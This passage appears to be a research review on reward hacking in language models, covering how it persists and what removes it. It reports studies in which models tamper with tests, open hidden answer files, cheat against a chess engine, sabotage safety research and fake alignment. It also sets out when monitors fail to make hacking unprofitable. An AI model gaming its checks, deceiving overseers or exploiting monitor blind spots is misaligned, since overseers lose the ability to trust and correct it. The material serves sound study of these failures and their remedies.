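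The student comparison doesn't explain the stock phrases, which appear when no grader is present and persist when the user objects. Both facts fit the appetite comparison better. Fixed weights alone don't explain the persistence, because the same model will change many other things about its answers when a user asks. But the phrases may be more like a person's habit of saying "um" than an appetite. RL may therefore leave a model with some dispositions that depend on a grader and others that don't.

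### One set of weights, several personas

Some researchers suspect that a model has different personas for different settings. When RL rewards a hack, it may teach the model that hacking is acceptable both in general and in tasks like the one it hacked. Training the model to behave well in conversation cancels the general lesson but leaves the narrower one.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's logit of hacking starts at −4.6 everywhere, a probability of 1%. Training adds two parts to this logit, a general part that applies everywhere and a special part that applies only in tasks that look graded. Both start at zero. Each round of training on hackable tasks raises both parts by 1, and each round of conversation training lowers the general part by 1. After five rounds of each, the general part is back at 0 and the special part is 5. The model still hacks 1% of the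 time in conversation, but in tasks that look graded its logit is 0.4, a probability of about 60%.

In this example, signs of grading bring out a different persona, and the model doesn't need to want anything from a grader. One way to test this is to look at behaviour that a grader would have no reason to reward. A change of persona might affect that behaviour too, whereas a student who wants marks should change only what affects her marks.

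*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026) attempts such a test on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a script would verify the answer or a human would evaluate it. They measured the average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of prompt. They then used a technique called steering, adding this difference to the activations or subtracting it while the model worked on other tasks.

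Steering towards a human grader made the model more willing to give a better answer even if it would score lower, and more likely to play fairly against a chess engine that it could beat only by cheating. Steering towards a grading script made its answers about itself less agreeable and more Machiavellian, and made it more willing to bring about a man's death in a fictional scenario. The researchers can't see why an automated grader would reward that, so they think steering changed the model's persona as well as its expectations about scoring.

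Other results fit less well. When researchers steered the model towards a human, it flattered more and cheated more on ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests. The cheating surprised the researchers, who suggest that the model expected a person to read its explanation of what it had done.

A reader pointed out in a comment that the original prompts also changed both who was grading and what counted at the same time. A script checks whether an answer is correct, while a human might judge its overall quality. The reader separated the two and added a random change of the same size for comparison. In the table, "score gap" is how far the model's score exceeded the real quality of its answers.

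| What the steering changed | Chose to kill, steered towards human or quality | Chose to kill, steered towards machine or correctness | Score gap, steered towards human or quality | Score gap, steered towards machine or correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 14% | 84% | 5 | 32 |
| Only who grades | 32% | 74% | 8 | 30 |
| Only what counts | 22% | 92% | 11 | 16 |
| Random change, in opposite directions | 54% | 36% | 17 | 14 |

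The score gap depended mainly on who was grading. This fits the comparison with students, because a student may reasonably expect a machine to miss a trick that a person would notice. The choice to kill depended at least as much on what counted as on who was grading, which an ordinary wish for marks doesn't explain. But the random change also moved the killing rate by 18 percentage points, so small differences in those columns may mean nothing.

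Steering can also produce behaviour that no realistic prompt would. The researchers report early results from ordinary prompts that support the same conclusion, but they have studied only one model. The graders its developers used may also have little in common with either kind of grader in the prompts.

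## Whether reward hacking in language models lasts and what removes it

A model that has learned to hack may hack again later in the same session, after more training, or in a setting unlike the one where it learned. These kinds of persistence have different causes. Within a session the weights stay fixed, so only the text in the model's context can make it more likely to hack than it was at the start. Further training changes the weights, but it may change behaviour in one setting and not in another.

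### After the first hack

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with everything from the earlier games still in view. In Wordle, the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. The models could look through a set of files, one of which contained the answer, and a program recorded a hack whenever a model opened that file. The researchers ran the ten-game series 20 times with each of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respectively. Two other models never hacked in this set-up.

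A model often played several games before it opened the file containing the answer, but after that it almost always opened the file again in later games. The model's context now included the file's location, which can explain the repetition without the craving implied when Roth and colleagues call hacking addictive. A student who has found the answer key in a drawer doesn't need to be addicted to look there again. In a separate test, models hacked less when the hack was harder to carry out, so effort seems to matter.

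The record of its own cheating might also influence the model, since language models tend to continue a text in the way it began. Researchers could check this by telling a model where the file is before the model has opened it. If that model then opened the file as often as one that had already cheated, knowing the location would be enough to explain the result. Under either explanation, a new session without the old record should return the model to its original behavior.

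### From hacked tests to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what survives further training. They first taught a model about several hacks by describing them in its instructions or in synthetic training documents. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks whose graders these hacks could fool. One hack ended the program before any test could fail.

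The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to much broader misconduct "emergent misalignment".

The researchers then gave the model safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misconduct disappeared from tests that looked like a chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer task. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the training had worked, just as Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved where there was no clear grader.

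MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that did help: preventing the hacking, including more varied situations in the safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting reduced the misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model still learned to hack. Like the 70%, these percentages refer to the wider misconduct and not to the hacking itself, so a remedy could stop hacking from leading to sabotage and still leave a model that tampers with tests.

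Learning to reward hack doesn't always lead to wider misconduct. Other researchers trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks. Both models also hacked more in some unfamiliar tasks but showed almost none of the wider misconduct in Anthropic's tests.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) did reproduce the effect, using Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Misconduct rose only in the runs where the model learned to hack. The results may differ because Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b found their hacks by themselves, whereas Anthropic's researchers and Jose and Stastny described the hacks to their models beforehand. The descriptions may have led the models to associate hacking with a badly behaved AI.

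### Repairing the tests

Preventing a model from learning a hack is easier than removing the hack afterwards. In the earlier calculation, a rare hack spreads slowly because the model seldom tries it. Once the hack is common, the model seldom tries the alternatives, so they spread slowly for the same reason.

Suppose a model tampers with the test in 99% of its attempts, and its honest attempts succeed one time in five. The developer then repairs the test so that tampering scores 0. If the model makes eight attempts at each task, all eight will score 0 about 98% of the time, because the model rarely works honestly and usually fails when it does. When that happens, the weights don't change, as in the earlier puzzle where all four attempts failed.

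Jose and Stastny's models reached this kind of saturation. By the end of training they hacked in about 100% of attempts, and once all the attempts at a task earned the same score, the models practically stopped changing. Every attempt succeeded because the loophole was still open. Closing it at that point would have made nearly every attempt fail, which would also have left RL almost no differences in score to learn from.

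A model may even lose the ability it would need to recover. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Its proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. But when they tested it without the loophole, its true reward was 0.19 after one pass through the training problems and zero after two. If the loophole had been repaired at that stage, RL would have had no honest successes to reinforce.

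Hacking can also persist under RL when a model can pass every test honestly. If the loophole is still open, hacking and honest work both score 1, so the reward doesn't favour either.

Indonesia's computerised exams and New York's central marking also closed loopholes, but people could respond to those changes before experiencing them. A student who hears that a new exam has no leaked answers can stop looking for answer sheets. A developer can tell a model that the tests are sound, but RL changes the model's weights only through the scores of its own attempts.

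### Punishing the hacks that remain

A penalty makes a hack score worse than an honest failure, so training can discourage hacking even when no attempt succeeds. The table uses the same units of training as before and starts with a model that tampers in 99% of attempts. It assumes the developer has repaired the test and detects every attempt to tamper.

| Honest work succeeds | Penalty for tampering | Time to fall to 50% | Time to fall to 1% | Time to fall to 0.1% |
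|---|---|---|---|---|
| One time in five | None | 541 | 1,082 | 5,605 |
| One time in five | 1 point | 90 | 180 | 934 |
| Never | None | Never | Never | Never |
| Never | 1 point | 108 | 216 | 1,121 |

When honest work sometimes succeeds, the penalty makes hacking decline six times as fast. But the hacking rate still takes about four times as long to fall from 1% to 0.1% as from 99% to 1%, because training can penalise the model only when it hacks, which makes penalties rarer as hacking declines.

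Unlike a penalty in RL, a threat can deter people without punishing them. In the online experiment on honour codes, a stern warning roughly halved cheating without anyone having to catch the participants first.

Detection also matters more if the loophole stays open. Suppose an undetected hack scores 1 and a detected one scores −1. If a monitor catches 30% of hacks, a hack scores 0.4 on average. That is twice the score for honest work in the example, so training will continue to reinforce hacking. The monitor has to catch more than 40% of hacks before honest work scores higher. Even then, any type of hack that it always misses will score 1, and training will favour that type.

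For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a warning is an instruction. Roth and colleagues gave models the rules of a game, told them to follow the rules, or explicitly forbade hacking. The models hacked less as the instructions became stricter, but the ban didn't stop it entirely. Raising the stakes had little effect. Claude and Gemini hacked somewhat less when the researchers told them they would be replaced if they lost, whereas the Mexican students cheated more when higher scores brought money.

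An instruction not to hack may have less effect once training has rewarded hacking. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader accepted a test function that the model wrote, even if it tested nothing. After reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 49.8% of attempts under the instructions used in training and in 53.6% when told not to hack.

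The researchers also added a severe ban on hacking partway through RL training of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and the models' reasoning didn't mention the ban. Training still rewarded hacking, so it could teach the models to ignore the instruction.

### Good behaviour learned elsewhere

Safety training usually rewards or demonstrates good behaviour in many kinds of conversation. It could weaken a bad tendency everywhere, or only in situations that resemble those conversations. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. This training also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

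After all 10,000 examples, harmful answers to ordinary questions had almost disappeared. They were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for an answer in a format that resembled code, but the rate was still only 0.41%. Some of the tendency therefore remained when the prompt asked for this format, but the later training had probably removed most of it, since models trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation gave harmful answers to the same kind of prompt 22.3% of the time.

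Those mixed models looked much safer without the cue, giving harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the training examples. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. It gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

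These fine-tuning experiments were fairly small, and none involved RL on a hackable task. But they offer a possible explanation for why misconduct persisted in agentic work after conversational safety training at Anthropic. More varied training should leave fewer settings where misconduct persists, but developers can include only the settings they think of.

They won't necessarily learn from a few tests which settings they have missed. In Roth and colleagues' games, the model GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs where it could, but opened a hidden answer in only 10% of runs that offered one.

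A model's misconduct can return in a new setting, much as a rat's extinguished habit does, an effect called renewal. The rat's habit tends to fade again if it goes unrewarded, but a released model's misconduct will continue until someone changes the model or its instructions.

### Giving permission

In inoculation prompting, the developer permits hacking during training and withdraws the permission afterwards, which is almost the opposite of punishing it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the cues for bad behaviour outside ordinary use. RL can then make the model more likely to hack when it has permission, with less effect on how it behaves without permission.

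Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as good behaviour in this case, a technique called inoculation. The model still learned to hack, but it showed about as little wider misconduct as models that had never learned to hack. They cite an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

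Its effect on hacking itself also varies. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on Countdown prompts with an added line about making the test pass. Two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time with the line present and almost never when it was removed. They conclude that the hacking depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised.

Zhao and colleagues had less success. Their model hacked in 42–55% of attempts with ordinary RL, depending on its instructions, and in 23–45% with inoculation. The lowest rate came from using the model's default instructions, but it varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Research that Jose and Stastny mention suggests that the wording matters, and that complex traits may require quite specific permission.

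If the habit depends on the wording, similar wording may bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they later repeated that instruction with other questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were harmful if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a different model, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced a similar effect from 18.4% to 3.1%. RL normally uses a model's own answers and often includes its reasoning, so this effect of inoculation may be weaker after RL than after fine-tuning.

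Even an instruction that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can trigger the trained behavior. In another of their experiments, training examples taught a model to take on Hitler's persona when a question had a particular format. The inoculation prompt told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never used the persona without that prompt, but some used it when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

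Telling an inoculated model not to hack might similarly cue it to hack. Zhao and colleagues' inoculated model hacked more under a ban (39%) than under its default instructions (23%). The training runs varied too much to show that the ban caused the increase, but developers who use inoculation should test prohibitions as well as ordinary prompts.

Where inoculation works, it supports the comparison with students over the one with innate appetites, as predicted earlier, because permission changes what copying means to a student but not how sweet a cake tastes.

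If changing what hacking means to the model were enough, though, a lasting belief that hacking is acceptable should work as well as a line in the prompt. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of hacking, even when an opponent argued against it, and judged its own hacks more favourably. They then ran the same RL without permission to hack in the prompt.

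Learning from the documents that hacking was acceptable made the model's misconduct worse. Its combined misconduct score ended between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25–0.36 for hacking models that had not read the documents. The documents had already increased one kind of misconduct before RL, but the result held when the researchers left out the test for it.

In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny's documents did affect later learning. These documents linked hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and the model gave more answers based on consequences after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily override one learned in pretraining, such as the association between hacking and being untrustworthy. They tested only one main model, and a much larger or more specific set of documents might have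 overridden that association.

A student who sincerely believed copying was allowed would presumably still believe it during the exam, but Llama's stated belief didn't protect it from what it learned in RL. This supports the earlier suspicion that inoculation mainly associates the hack with certain words. The experiment that asked people not to be a "cheater" also relied on wording, but its supposed effect came from how people wanted to see themselves.

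A related method, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, adds labels that describe how an answer will be evaluated. It is meant to teach the model, from weak feedback, how to behave under a stronger evaluation. It has had two small trials, which the researchers present only as initial evidence.

### Keeping the ordinary assistant unchanged

Zhao and colleagues explain the mixed results of inoculation by proposing that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour even when a prompt asks for another one. Training under a prompt close to this default persona can change it and spread a habit widely, whereas training under a more distant prompt is more likely to keep the habit from spreading.

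The researchers tested this on 120 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two original models, four behaviours and 15 sets of instructions. Before training, they measured how far each set of instructions moved the original model's activations from their usual state. Habits learned under instructions that moved the activations further generally spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to hack as "a helpful assistant", it hacked in 69% of attempts under those instructions and about as often under others.

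A behaviour that a model learned under non-default instructions also tended to spread further if the researchers had first taught the model another behaviour, even an unrelated one, under its default instructions. This could make repair harder, because the effect of later training depends partly on what the model learned before.

Their remedy, persona-preserving regularization, adds a penalty for changing the model's default behaviour. The quantity that training tries to make small is

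$$L_{\text{RL}} + w\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the first term is the usual one for RL and w sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the current model's replies under its default instructions are from those of the original model.

The penalty is especially large when a rare behaviour becomes common, so it discourages new behaviour more than improvement at something the model already did. Suppose the original model writes an empty test function in 0.1% of its replies and the current one does so in 50%. If we sort replies only by whether they contain an empty test function, the divergence is about 2.8. If a sound method of solving problems goes from 30% to 50% of replies, the divergence is only 0.09.

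The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B and its faulty grader. The hacking rates cover four sets of instructions, including the ban. Accuracy is the share of problems the model solved under the instructions used in ordinary RL.

| Training | Hacking rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary RL | 42–55% | 45.4% |
| RL with inoculation | 23–45% | 39.1% |
| RL with a penalty on change under the training instructions | 0% | 40.7% |
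| RL with persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

The new method almost eliminated hacking while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. The older penalty, which discourages change under the training instructions themselves, prevented hacking just as well. The new method's advantage is therefore its accuracy, but the difference of 3.5 percentage points is only about as large as the standard deviation between its own training runs (3.8 points). The researchers tested it in RL on only one small model with one loophole.

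A school could do something similar by having pupils write ordinary essays for part of each week while they prepare for an exam, so that exam tricks don't take over their writing. But a teacher can't compare a pupil with a saved copy from the start of the school year and correct every difference. The method depends on having such a copy, and on that copy not already hacking.

### Limiting how the weights can change

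Deng and colleagues restrict the weights directly. They first train a model briefly on sound examples and find the main directions in which its weights move. During RL, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. They hoped this would prevent hacking because they had found that training runs with hacking moved away from their early direction more than clean runs did.

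Limiting RL to a few directions delayed reward hacking. Ordinary RL reached a high proxy reward through the loophole within about 50 steps. Versions limited to five or ten directions did so at about step 200, and a version limited to one direction still hadn't after 400 steps. After two passes through the problems, the restricted models had true rewards of 0.51–0.53, while the true reward under ordinary RL had fallen to zero.

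These preliminary results come from one model with three billion weights, tested only on mathematics. The method also needs sound examples to find the trusted directions. If some of those examples contain cheats, as o4-mini's did in the Countdown experiment, one of the trusted directions might lead towards hacking.

A human counterpart to this method is hard to find. A teacher can restrict what a pupil practises, but not which connections in the pupil's brain can change during practice. Genes influence how a brain can learn, so the method partly resembles an innate constraint, but it opposes the shortcut, whereas a taste for sugar would encourage it.

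### How to tell whether the habit has gone

The last two methods and most of the inoculation experiments prevented a habit from forming, rather than removing hacking from a model that already did it. The experiments with later safety training began after the misconduct had formed, and some of it remained after the training.

A low rate of hacking in ordinary tests doesn't prove that a habit is gone. A model that tampers in one attempt out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not tampering at all in 1,000 attempts. It may also tamper more often when the prompt contains something from the original training, such as the same file names, a visible score or the wording of an inoculation prompt. Testing with these cues can reveal a suppressed habit, but it can't rule out one that appears only with an untested cue.

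A better test would reopen the loophole. The developer could give the same hackable tasks to the repaired model and to a copy saved before it learned to hack, then compare how quickly they start hacking. In the earlier calculation, a model that still tampers in 0.1% of attempts takes about 1,300 units of training to reach 50%, and one that tampers in 0.01% takes about 12,500, though both would look almost perfect in an ordinary test. If the repaired model relearned the hack much faster than the saved copy learned it, the repair would have suppressed the habit without fully removing it.
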